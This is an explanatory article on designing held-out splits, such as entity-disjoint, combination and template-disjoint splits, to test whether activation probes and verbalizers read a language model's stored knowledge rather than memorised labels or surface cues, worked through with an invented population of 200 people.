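# Held-out entity and combination splits for testing decoders of what a neural network knows

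## What an activation decoder is, and how it can score well without reading the network's knowledge

An activation decoder is a function that takes a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and outputs an answer about the network. Researchers train decoders because a network may contain a fact that doesn't appear in the text it reads or writes, and a working decoder would let an auditor find that fact without questioning the network. But because a decoder learns from examples, it can give right answers for reasons unrelated to the network under study. The usual safeguard is a held-out split, in which the experimenter keeps some people, places or questions out of the decoder's training and scores it only on those. What a good score can mean depends on which things the experimenter keeps out.

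### A population of 200 invented people

Suppose an experimenter invents 200 people and gives each of them six attributes: country of origin, and favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Each attribute has ten possible values. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented population of this size with these attributes. Suppose also that the 200 people have realistic names, and that one of them is Mohammad Aziz, who is taken from a smaller population in the same paper. He comes from Pakistan, eats biryani, drinks Kashmiri chai, and likes classical music, cricket and Scrabble. The experimenter writes many biographies of each person in varied wording and trains a language model to predict their text word by word. This model is the target network, the one whose knowledge is in question.

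Each fact in the biographies has three parts. The entity is the person or thing the fact is about (Mohammad Aziz), the relation is the kind of fact (country of origin), and the value is the answer (Pakistan). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these parts subject, relation and object, and gives the example of Paris, "capital city of" and France. Two hundred entities with six relations each make 1,200 facts.

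This Mohammad Aziz is imaginary and nobody has written about him anywhere else, so a network that reliably completes all six of his attributes must have learned them from the biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adds that invented biographies let an experimenter tell recall from reasoning when no fact follows from any other. That holds only if the experimenter draws each attribute independently. Mohammad Aziz's attributes plainly are not independent, since anyone who knows that he comes from Pakistan has a fair chance of guessing cricket.

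To find out what information the target network holds about him, the experimenter runs it on a short text that contains his name but none of his attributes, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which follows the template "My name is x". The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and these vectors are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Li and colleagues trained on their biographies, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. Their simplest decoder takes one vector per person, from layer 15 at the last token, where the network has processed the whole name. The text doesn't contain the word "Pakistan", so if the vector carries it, the network must have supplied it.

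### Three families of decoder

A probe is a small decoder that predicts a single label or number. In the linear version described by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the probe multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For country of origin, A has ten rows of 4,096 numbers, one row per country, and training adjusts these numbers until the right country scores highest for each training person. Each training pair consists of a vector and a value, such as the vector from "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and the label Pakistan. Each relation gets its own probe, so the example needs six. Even this small decoder has 40,960 weights in A, for at most 200 people. Because there are so many more dimensions than people, a linear probe can fit any assignment of countries to people,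 even a random one, barring unlucky coincidences among the vectors. Li and colleagues penalised large weights to limit this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a similar classifier on a sentence containing only a person's name, but they also let training make a small adjustment to the network's input embeddings, so they call their probes "nearly linear".

The linear map for one relation outputs a vector, whereas a probe picks from a list. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write the map as W·s + b. Here s is the activation at the last token of the entity's name, taken at an intermediate layer, and the result should approximate the late-layer vector from which the network would produce the value. For favourite food, the map takes the vector for Mohammad Aziz to one that the target network's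 own output layer turns into "biryani". Such a map can in principle produce a food that none of its training pairs contained, which a probe with ten fixed rows cannot do.

Researchers obtain W in two ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains one map per relation on pairs of entity and value, with the output layer's vector for the value as the target. Hernandez and colleagues use the network's derivatives instead. They measure how the late vector shifts when s shifts slightly, average this over eight example facts, and keep regression on pairs as a comparison. The choice of method affects what a score can show, because a W built from derivatives approximates the network's own calculation, while a W fitted by regression has nearly 17 million entries at this vector size and can store many answers supplied by the person fitting it.

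A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) patches the activations into a copy of the target network and fine-tunes that copy on questions with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) writes placeholder tokens into the question, one per activation. At an early layer, it rescales each activation to the length of the vector already at its placeholder and adds it to that vector. Each training example for a verbalizer consists of activations, a question and an answer. *Activation Oracles* used about a million examples, covering questions about the standing instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and requests to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the ones that produced the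 activations. The training need not mention the 200 people. The experimenter can train on general material and then ask for a person's favourite food, or train on questions about some of the 200 and test on the rest. Some verbalizers need no additional training. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into another run of a language model and lets it continue.

### The claim, and three other ways to score well

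People who report a high decoder score usually want to claim that the target network already held the value and the decoder only extracted it. But the decoder may instead have learned the answers from its own training pairs. Later work keeps returning to Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or "the probe just learned the task".

Before testing a decoder, researchers need to check that the target network has learned the facts, because otherwise no decoder could read them from it. Hernandez and colleagues keep only facts that the network completes correctly, and Li and colleagues test their network with openings such as "x is from". But even if the network has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, the decoder may get "Pakistan" from somewhere else.

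A decoder may answer correctly by remembering its own training labels. For example, its training might include the vector from "My name is Mohammad Aziz" with the label Pakistan, and the test might use the vector from "I met Mohammad Aziz". The two vectors differ, but both carry his name, so a decoder that picks out the name can repeat the label without using anything the target network learned from the biographies. A copy of the network that never trained on the biographies would still have to represent the words in its input. Its vectors would therefore still distinguish Mohammad Aziz from everyone else, and a decoder with the same training labels could do as well on them. Hewitt and Liang's control task tests a probe's ability to learn labels this way. It gives each word a random label, so any success at predicting the labels must come from the probe's own learning. In the running example,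 the experimenter would assign each person a random country after the target network had finished training, then measure how well a probe could learn the assignments.

If we keep Mohammad Aziz out of the decoder's training altogether, the decoder can't have memorized his label, but it may still guess it from surface cues, which are features of the input text that predict the answer without the target network's knowledge. If training included a dozen people with names common in Pakistan, all labeled Pakistan, a decoder can learn to predict the country from the spelling of a name and apply this to him. It can guess biryani and cricket the same way, since those attributes cluster with the country. The decoder would again do just as well with the copy of the network without biographies.

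A cue can also lie outside the name. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a written chain of reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Success varies with position along the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. A decoder needs no cue at all if one value is common enough. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, 13.7 per cent of the employers have their headquarters in New York, so a decoder that always answers "New York" when asked where someone works is right about that often.

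The decoder's own knowledge of the world is mainly a concern with verbalizers, because a verbalizer starts out as a language model that has already learned about names, countries and food, while a linear probe starts with no such knowledge. A verbalizer can recover "Mohammad Aziz" from the activations, which is text inversion, and then answer from its own weights. The result looks like a guess from spelling, but the link between name and country comes from the verbalizer's earlier training, so removing people from the question-and-answer pairs does not weaken it. Shuffling the attributes reveals the problem. In a shuffled population that Li and colleagues built, Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. A verbalizer that answers "Pakistan" for him has not read the target network's knowledge, but the same answer would have counted as correct on the unshuffled population.

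Experimenters often make the verbalizer from a copy of the target network, which can cause a less obvious problem. If they make the copy after training the target on the biographies, the verbalizer also contains the 1,200 facts and needs to read only a name from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by training the verbalizer from the original model and then applying it to a separate copy that has learned the biographies.

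All three explanations can contribute to one score. If a country verbalizer is right for 36 people out of 40, some of those answers might come from memory, some from spelling, some from the verbalizer's own weights and the rest from the target network. The score alone doesn't show how many came from each source.

### Training, validation and test sets

Experimenters divide their examples into training, validation and test sets. They fit the decoder's weights on the training set and use the validation set for choices that training does not make, such as which layer to read, how heavily to penalise large weights, or how to word a question. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two question wordings for each of their secret-keeping tests and picked between them on validation prompts. The test set should play no part in these decisions, because an experimenter who tries twenty layers and reports the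 best test score has partly selected for luck. The validation set needs to be separated from the training set in the same way as the test set, because otherwise the experimenter may pick the layer at which the decoder can most easily rely on remembering its training examples.

The common way to make the division is a random row split. Each example is a row in a table, and a random draw decides which set it joins. With five templates, the 200 people and six relations give 6,000 rows, a few of which might fall out like this:

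| Text given to the target network | Relation | Value | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| My name is Mohammad Aziz | country | Pakistan | training |
| I met Mohammad Aziz | country | Pakistan | test |
| My name is Mohammad Aziz | sport | cricket | training |
| My name is Maria Silva | food | pizza | test |
| I met Maria Silva | food | pizza | training |

Both test rows have the same person, relation and value as a training row, under a different template. In a table of this shape, the same is true of almost every test row. A decoder that has memorised which value goes with which name will therefore pass the test, even though no row occurs twice.

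A random row split estimates how well a classifier will do on further rows of the same kind, which makes it the right choice for many purposes, such as testing a spam filter. The tester of a decoder already has the values for these people and wants to know where the decoder's answers come from. A random row split gives little evidence about that, because it tests only the weakest form of generalisation, from some vectors for a person to other vectors for the same person, on a question whose answer the decoder has already seen. A high score doesn't rule out any of the three rival explanations, though a low score would still be informative, since a decoder that fails even this test has probably fitted accidents of individual vectors.

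The exception is a table with exactly one row per person, as happens with a single relation and a single template. Splitting the rows then also splits the people, so the decoder cannot have memorized any test person's label during training. This protection is lost if the experimenter adds a second template and again splits the rows at random.

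## Choosing what to hold out

The 6,000 rows about the invented people form a three-dimensional grid of 200 people, six relations and five templates. Each cell holds one row, such as the vector from "I met Mohammad Aziz" paired with a question about his sport and the answer "cricket". A split assigns each cell to the training set or the test set. A random row split assigns cells individually, while the stricter splits hold out whole slices of the grid.

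### How much a random row split overlaps

Suppose each row has a 20 per cent chance of going to the test set. The fact in any test row also occurs in four other rows, one for each remaining template. It is missing from training only if all four of those rows also went to the test set, which happens with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. So about 99.8 per cent of test rows, all but about two of the 1,200 on average, have their fact in training under another wording. Each person has 30 rows, so almost every test row is about someone who also appears in training.

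With T templates the overlap is 1 − 0.2^(T−1), or 80 per cent for two templates. With one template the overlap is zero, so the decoder is tested on new facts. Nearly all of those facts are still about people in the training set, because a test person's other five relations almost never all land in the test set.

Overlap between the training and test sets can raise or lower a score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports higher scores when questions about the same person appear in both sets. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), near-copies with opposite labels lowered accuracy to 0.244, compared with 0.56 under a clean split.

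### Removing slices of the grid

An entity-disjoint split holds out whole people. If the experimenter draws 40 of the 200 for testing, the decoder trains on 4,800 rows about the other 160 and is tested on 1,200 rows, as many as in the random split. Those 1,200 rows cover only 240 facts, each repeated five times, whereas the random test set includes rows for about 800 facts, so the entity-disjoint test provides less evidence than its row count suggests.

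A group holdout also removes whole people, but chooses them by a shared property, such as being from Pakistan. With ten countries, holding out one removes about 20 people and 600 rows. The aim is to remove the training examples that most resemble the test people. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, make a similar distinction for biological data. Their identity-based splits only keep the same molecule from appearing on both sides, while their similarity-based splits also try to keep similar molecules on the same side. They measure leakage by adding up the similarity of every pair of items that the split separates. Finding the split with the least leakage is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. Their software instead clusters the items and distributes the clusters. On their molecular benchmarks,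 splits with less leakage tended to produce larger drops from the random-split score.

A combination split holds out individual facts and keeps every person in training. For example, the experimenter holds out Mohammad Aziz's sport in all five templates while still training on his country and food and on other people's sports. Holding out one fact per person, spread evenly over the relations, gives 200 test facts and 1,000 test rows. The decoder can't have memorised the label for a test fact, but it may still infer Aziz's sport, cricket, from his country, Pakistan, if sport and country are correlated.

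A template-disjoint split removes one wording for every entity, which gives 1,200 test rows. Each test fact still appears in training under the four other wordings, so this split tests whether the decoder copes with new wording but doesn't rule out memorization of the facts. The experimenter also needs to say whether the wording was missing from the decoder's training or the target network's. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trains networks on invented capital cities in up to five request forms, and counts a form as held out only if it is absent from both training stages of both the network and its control. That definition concerns the target network's training, whereas a template-disjoint split concerns the decoder's. Both matter because a target network that fails to recall a fact under an unfamiliar wording will lower the score of even a perfect decoder.

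A relation-disjoint split holds out one relation, such as sport, for every person, which gives 1,000 test rows. It only suits decoders that take the relation as input, as a verbalizer does when it reads a question, because a separate probe for sport would have no training data.

The experimenter can also hold out two axes at once, such as 40 people and one template. The test set then contains only those people in that template (240 rows), and the training set contains the other 160 people in the other four templates (3,840 rows). The remaining 1,920 rows combine a held-out person with a training template, or a training person with the held-out template. Adding them to training would expose the decoder to the test people or the test wording. Joeres and colleagues discard such rows, and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does the same with word pairs. It assigns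 each dictionary form to one side of the split and drops every triple whose words fall on both sides.

The leftover rows can still be useful for testing. Half of them, 960 rows, test the decoder on new people in familiar wording, and the other 960 test it on familiar people in new wording. If the score falls on the 240 rows where both the person and the wording are new, these two sets help show which change caused the fall.

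Biologists who predict links between pairs use a similar breakdown, which they credit to Park and Marcotte. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* applies it to links between diseases and microRNAs (short RNA molecules), and sorts test pairs into four classes: training included both members, only the microRNA, only the disease, or neither. If we replace the microRNA with the person and the disease with the relation, these become the combination split, the relation-disjoint split, the entity-disjoint split, and a split that holds out both axes. Both members of a protein pair are the same kind of thing, so *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses only three classes.

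| Split | Test rows | What a good score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random row | 1,200 | Fitting accidents of single vectors | Memorised facts, guesses from names, the decoder's own knowledge |
| Entity-disjoint (40 people) | 1,200 | Memorised labels for the test people | Guesses from names, the decoder's own knowledge |
| Group holdout (one country) | about 600 | Also, guesses learned from other members of the group | Cues shared across groups, the decoder's own knowledge |
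| Combination (one fact per person) | 1,000 | A memorised label for the test fact | Inference from the person's other attributes, guesses from names, the decoder's own knowledge |
| Template-disjoint (one template) | 1,200 | Dependence on the training wordings | Memorised facts, guesses from names, the decoder's own knowledge |
| Relation-disjoint (one relation) | 1,000 | Memorised answers to the test question | Inference from other attributes, the decoder's own knowledge |
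| Entity and template | 240 | Memorised labels for the test people, dependence on the training wordings | Guesses from names, the decoder's own knowledge |
| Entity and relation | 200 | Memorised labels for the test people and for the test question | The decoder's own knowledge, including what it knows about names |

The decoder's own knowledge, which matters mainly for verbalizers, appears in every row because no choice of cells can remove it.

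### When a score can come only from the target network

One condition covers all these cases. Let Y be the correct answer to a test question and X the text given to the target network. Let D be everything used to build the decoder: its starting weights, its training pairs, and any choices the experimenter made using validation data. If Y is statistically independent of X and D taken together, then, apart from luck on a finite test set, a decoder can beat chance only by using information from the target network's weights.

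The activations depend only on the text and the target network's weights, so the decoder's answer depends only on X, D and those weights. If X and D carry no information about Y, nothing computed from them alone can do better on average than always giving the most common value. With ten equally common countries, that gives an accuracy of 10 per cent. Any higher average accuracy must come from information in the weights, which can reach the decoder only through the activations.

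If the experimenter assigns countries at random, the name Mohammad Aziz alone carries no information about his country. But a decoder can look up the answer by using the name together with a memorised table of training labels. A random row split fails in this way even when the values are random.

To meet the condition, the experimenter must draw the values independently of the names and of each other, keep every test fact out of the decoder's training, and build the decoder from a model that was never trained on the biographies. Independent draws rule out a quota, such as exactly 20 people per country. Under a quota, a country that is more common among the training people must be rarer among the test people, so the training labels carry some information about the test answers. Real facts, such as the pairing of Paris with France, can rarely meet the condition, because names give clues to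 values and any pretrained verbalizer was trained on text about them. For these facts, the experimenter has to measure the floor, which is the score that surface cues alone can reach on the same split, and account separately for what the verbalizer learned in pretraining.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) comes close to fully meeting the condition. The target networks are looped transformers, which pass activations through the same block of layers several times. The paper divides invented people into three groups and draws each value uniformly, regardless of the name. The target network trains on the biographies of groups A and B, the decoder trains only on group A, and neither trains on group C. The decoder is a linear map fitted at each depth, followed by the target network's frozen output layer.

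The decoder's score, in bits, is the entropy of the uniform draw minus the decoder's cross-entropy (its average log-loss). A uniform guess scores zero, and a perfect decoder of birth city, which has 200 possible values, scores log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. After the last loop, the decoder averaged 8.93 of a possible 9.32 bits across five attributes on group B. On group C it scored below zero for every attribute at every depth, because confident wrong answers have a higher log-loss than a uniform guess. The decoder was the same for both groups and the names gave it no information about the attributes, so the gap between B and C must come from the target network having trained on B.

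Massoli and colleagues also checked how well the activations separate one person from another. People in group C, whom the target network had never encountered, were almost exactly as separable as those in group A. The two groups differed only in how well their activations grouped by correct value. This is direct evidence that a network's activations can identify even people it has learned nothing about.

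This design doesn't fully meet the condition. D's frozen output layer comes from the target network, which was trained on group B's biographies, so D is not entirely free of the answers. The leak is probably small, because an output layer can store far fewer facts about thousands of people than a whole network can. Massoli and colleagues caution that their controls don't prove that fitting the decoder adds no information.

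If the verbalizer is copied from the target network after that network has learned the biographies, the condition fails completely, since D then contains all the target network's weights and therefore Y. An entity-disjoint split doesn't help, because the decoder's weights held the answer before it was trained on activations. The facts still come from weights that learned them, but the score no longer shows that the activations carry anything beyond the name.

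We can test for this by giving the decoder knowledge that the target network lacks. Li and colleagues did so with an invented population of 200 people. When both networks had trained on the population, their fine-tuned verbalizer averaged 24 per cent over the six attributes. When only the verbalizer had trained on it, so that the activations came from a network that knew nothing about these people, it averaged 27 per cent. Patchscopes, which they mark more leniently, went from 35 to 37 per cent. A decoder that was reading the target network's knowledge should have scored lower in the second case. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since no attribute had more than ten possible values and the verbalizer had learned what they were, but lucky guesses wouldn't be evidence that it was reading the activations either.

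Starting from the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues do, repairs this part of the design.

### Answers missing from the decoder's training

Holding out people can accidentally hold out attribute values too, such as a country that no training person comes from. A country probe can't output a country that isn't on its list. Adding a row of weights for the missing country doesn't help, because training raises a country's score only on examples where that country is the right answer and lowers it on all the others. With no such examples, training only lowers the new country's score. The probe will fail on everyone from that country, even if the target network knows where they come from.

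Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, gives a clear example of the effect. The target network is LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. Lu trained a linear probe on 1,000 text sequences to identify the hidden token at each masked position, and tested it on 200 others. The probe chose among 3,428 tokens on average, but for 33.4 per cent of the test positions the correct token had never been a correct answer in training. The results at the last step were:

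| Test positions | Correct on first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Token seen in probe training | 23.4% | 44.1% |
| Token not seen in probe training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 15.5% | 29.4% |

A probe that gets 23.4 per cent on two thirds of the positions and nothing on the rest should average 15.6 per cent, which matches the reported 15.5 to within rounding. So this probe could not have got a third of the test right, and its zeros there don't show whether the activations carry those tokens. Lu therefore relies on rank order when comparing it with other probes, such as one for parts of speech, and doesn't read much into the size of the gap.

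An entity-disjoint split of the 200 people rarely leaves a test value without training examples. With ten equally likely countries and 160 training people, each country has about 16 examples. A group holdout always removes the value that defines the group. If the experimenter holds out everyone from Pakistan, the country probe must score zero on them. The test can still use their drinks and sports, provided that people in the training set share those values. In any split, the experimenter should count how many test values occur in training and report results separately for those that do and those that don't.

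Another remedy is to use a decoder that can build new answers from familiar parts. Massoli and colleagues had 67,200 possible birth dates. In their smallest population, they had at most 12,000 people to train the decoder on, so most of the dates can't have occurred in its training. Their decoder predicts each date as three successive tokens, which do recur across people, and it still came close to the maximum score on people it had not trained on. During scoring, the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one, which is easier than producing a whole date unaided.

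A verbalizer may still have this problem, even though it can in principle write any word. Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on another population, which the verbalizers had never seen and in which both the people and the attribute values were invented. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target network had learned the facts. Li and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may be limited to their own knowledge of the world, but the zeros would also follow if a verbalizer struggles to spell out a made-up country it has never seen. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the people invented but give them ordinary values, such as France and skiing, assigned at random.

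### What a split does not control

A split controls only the axes along which the experimenter divides the data. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how much can go wrong along another axis. They study steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations to change its output, whereas decoding only reads the activations. But in both cases the experimenter fits something on one set of examples and uses another set to argue that it has captured the right thing.

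Their benchmark presents a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis. "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails that Bob is a friend of Alice, while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts the claim that Alice is married to herself. The benchmark has six named splits, and most of them correspond to slices of the grid:

| Name in the benchmark | What differs between training and evaluation |
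|---|---|
| iid | Nothing by design: a random division |
| entity_disjoint_drop | Evaluation excludes the entities that occur in training |
| entity_disjoint_generate | Evaluation uses entirely new entity names |
| pair_disjoint | Pairings of entity and relation |
| property_disjoint | Relations |
| length_ood | Evaluation uses longer chains of reasoning |

The main network in the study, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answers "entailment" almost every time. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between its activations on successes and on failures, but the vector mostly pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". When they applied it only to the kinds of problem where the right answer is "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which on its own would look like better reasoning. When they applied it to 500 problems of kinds that the network had already mastered,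 all with the right answer "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298.

Testing on new names would not have exposed this fault. Yuan and Vlachos use different entities in each split, but a vector that favours "contradiction" succeeds on any set of contradictions, whoever they are about. They found the fault by changing the correct answer, an axis that none of the six splits covers. A decoder that favours a common value, such as "cricket", has the same fault.

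Before any steering, the network scored 49.8 per cent on pair_disjoint and 49.9 on entity_disjoint_generate, but 99.5 on both property_disjoint and length_ood. Yuan and Vlachos's counts suggest that these differences come from the mix of labels in each split. Over the six splits combined, the network recognised 99.7 per cent of the 11,427 entailments and none of the 4,957 contradictions, so its accuracy on each split is almost exactly the share of entailments in that split. A split that is half contradictions therefore gives about 50 per cent, whether or not the names are new. Yuan and Vlachos instead take the low scores as a sign that the network is sensitive to unfamiliar entities and pairings.

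An experimenter who wants to compare scores across splits should therefore keep the mix of correct answers the same in each. Joeres and colleagues' software includes a constraint that every part of the data must contain close to its proper share of each class. When the data don't allow this, as in a group holdout where most of the test people share a country and a cuisine, measuring accuracy separately for each value shows whether the decoder is doing more than repeating one common answer.

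## Splitting by entity

An entity-disjoint split works only if no information about the people in the test set leaks into training, but in most datasets it can leak in several ways.

### Making the split

Before splitting the data, the experimenter has to work out which rows concern the same entity. Some entities have several names, such as Burma and Myanmar, and large datasets often list one person twice under different spellings. If training contains "Mohammad Aziz" and the test contains "M. Aziz", the two sets share no name, but the vectors may be similar enough for the decoder to reuse the label. Different entities can also share a name. The sentence "My name is Maria Silva" produces identical activations whichever Maria Silva it refers to, so everyone with that name belongs on the same side of the split. To handle both cases, the experimenter can link any two records that share an identifier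 or a name and treat each linked cluster as one entity. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid both problems by giving each of their invented people a unique full name.

The random draw then assigns whole clusters, keeping all rows of a cluster together whatever their relation or template. The validation set needs its own entities too. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying an entity from clues in a first-person reminiscence, divides its entities 70/10/20 between training, validation and test. With only 200 people, a single test set of 40 is small, and grouped cross-validation makes better use of the data by testing on every person once. The experimenter divides the people into five groups of 40, trains five decoders that each leave out a different group, and scores each decoder on the group left out of its training.

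A person can also appear in a dataset without being the subject of a question. In ScientistQA, a question set that appears in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a model must choose between two scientists, only one of whom fits a description. If the experimenter groups such questions by the correct answer alone, a test scientist can still turn up in training as the wrong option. If we pair our 200 people at random and only afterwards divide them 160 to 40, about 64 per cent of the pairs lie wholly in training, 4 per cent wholly in the test set, and 32 per cent have one person in each. Dropping the mixed pairs discards about a third of the data and leaves very little to test on. Splitting the people first, then drawing each wrong option from the same side as the right one, avoids this loss. Texts that mention two people need the same care, since the vector for one may carry information about the other.

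Answers that are also entities need checking for leaks between the training and test sets. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" state the same fact in reverse order, so training on the first reveals the second. An answer that is never used as an entity, such as cricket, should occur in both the training and test sets, because a probe can't output a value it never had as a training label.

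Most pipelines also transform the activations before passing them to the decoder. They may rescale each dimension to a common range, or use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the vectors vary most. The experimenter should compute these transformations from the training people and apply them unchanged to the test people, as *When the Wrong Key Wins* does within every fold. Including the test vectors in a rescaling usually does little harm if it doesn't use their labels. Steps that use the labels are far more dangerous. Suppose we look at all 200 people, keep the 50 dimensions out of 4,096 that best separate the countries, and only then split. With so many dimensions to choose from, some will match the test people's countries by luck, and the decoder will tend to beat chance on held-out people even if we assigned the countries at random.

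Finally, the experimenter should check that the sets are disjoint by intersecting their lists of identifiers, names and aliases. *IRC-Bench* does this for its entity lists and reports that every intersection is empty. It also searched the passages for each entity's aliases in Wikidata, a public database, since a passage that names its subject gives away the answer. That search removed 25 of 25,161 candidate passages (0.10 per cent). A language model that applied a broader standard to 500 test passages flagged 34 (6.8 per cent) as possible leaks. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest how much a search for exact names can miss.

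The benchmark measures the knowledge in language models, so it doesn't count it as a leak if the test entities appeared in a model's pretraining data, but for a verbalizer this earlier exposure is a problem.

### What overlap does to a score

ScientistQA shows how much the choice of split can matter. The task is to predict whether a language model's answer to a question is correct. *When the Wrong Key Wins* compares a multilayer probe, a small neural network that reads a middle layer's activations, with its own method. That method removes influential phrases from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two scientists shifts, though it also uses some compressed activations. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On questions where a separate check had shown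 that the model knew the relevant facts, the results were:

| Model | Multilayer probe, people kept apart | Multilayer probe, questions split at random | Phrase removal, people kept apart | Phrase removal, questions split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | .765 | .904 | .908 | .917 |
| Mistral | .681 | .867 | .824 | .846 |
| Qwen | .713 | .863 | .861 | .887 |

The multilayer probe scores 14 to 19 points lower under a grouped split, where no person appears in both the training and test sets, than under a random split. The other method loses less than 3 points. On Mistral, the probe scores slightly higher than the other method under the random split but 14 points lower under the grouped split. The choice of split can therefore change which method looks better, as well as how good each one looks.

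The 1,077 Llama questions concern 335 people, or about three questions each. If everyone had exactly three, a random 80/20 split would leave about 96 per cent of the test questions with a person who also appears in the training set. The probe can then learn that the model tends to do well on questions about one scientist and badly on questions about another. This is enough to raise the probe's score, even though it has memorised only which people are difficult and not any fact.

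The paper notes that the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random-split scores from separate single holdouts, so the protocol changed along with the split. Cross-validation alone can lower an AUROC if it ranks together the outputs of five classifiers that use slightly different scales. However, the phrase-removal method also switched from cross-validation to single holdouts and its score changed by only .009 on Llama, so the protocol probably explains only a small part of the probe's .139 gap. The paper's text also conflicts with its table. The text gives the probe's grouped score on Llama as .730, not .765, and says that the audit was not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table has figures for both. The Llama gap is large with either score, but the Mistral and Qwen gaps deserve less weight.

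The entity that has to stay on one side of the split can be a problem as well as a person. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a probe on the steps of a model's written reasoning, where each problem can have several reasoning traces. The paper used this probe to measure an effect, which was 0.085 when it split the data by trace and 0.037 when it split by problem. More than half of the apparent effect went away when the training data no longer included other attempts at the test problems.

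*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trains probes to estimate the probabilities of a process's hidden states from a language model's activations. These probabilities change slowly along a sequence, so a random split surrounds each test position with training positions that have almost the same answer. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² (the share of variance that the probe explains) was 0.986 under the random split, 0.970 when the probe trained on the start of a window and predicted the rest, and 0.976 on held-out sequences. But a median over many settings can hide the few where leakage changes the conclusion. For one process and model, R² fell from 0.88 under the random split to 0.64 and 0.74 under the two stricter splits, and a steady decline along one of that process's parameters appeared only under the stricter splits.

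Overlap between training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* trained a linear probe to detect when a passage contradicts what a model remembers. Its 852 activations came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the true answer in some passages with another of the same type, such as one person with another. The examples come in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. A random row split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with that split, as mentioned earlier, and 0.56 when both members of each pair stayed in the same set. Guessing would give about 0.5.

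The two texts in a pair are nearly the same, so their vectors can nearly coincide, but their labels are always opposite. A probe that has fitted the label of one text in training therefore tends to give its partner in the test set the same, wrong label. Under a random 80/20 split, 80 per cent of test rows have their partner in training. A probe that only copied the partner's label would get all of these wrong and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The actual accuracy of 24.4 per cent suggests that the probe was partly copying. An accuracy this far below chance is itself a warning sign, since reversing every answer would give 75.6 per cent.

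Leakage raises a score if rows about the same entity tend to share a label, and lowers it if their labels tend to differ. Rows about country of origin share a label, because Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan in every template. Labels can differ in a test of true and false statements. For example, "Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan" and "Mohammad Aziz comes from France" are nearly identical sentences with opposite labels.

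Leakage can distort the choice of layer, because a leaky validation score partly reflects how alike the pairs are, and pairs may be more alike at some layers than at others. Here it probably had little effect on the choice, since the leaky split picked layer 20, which also had about the best accuracy, 0.88, when pairs stayed together. But the experimenter could only know that by running the clean split.

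### Control tasks

Researchers worried about probes' memories before anyone built a verbalizer. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task replaces the real tags with random ones, drawing one of the same 45 for each distinct word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

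| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can learn random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't help. Selectivity with dropout was 4.1. Shrinking the probe increased selectivity and reduced accuracy only slightly.

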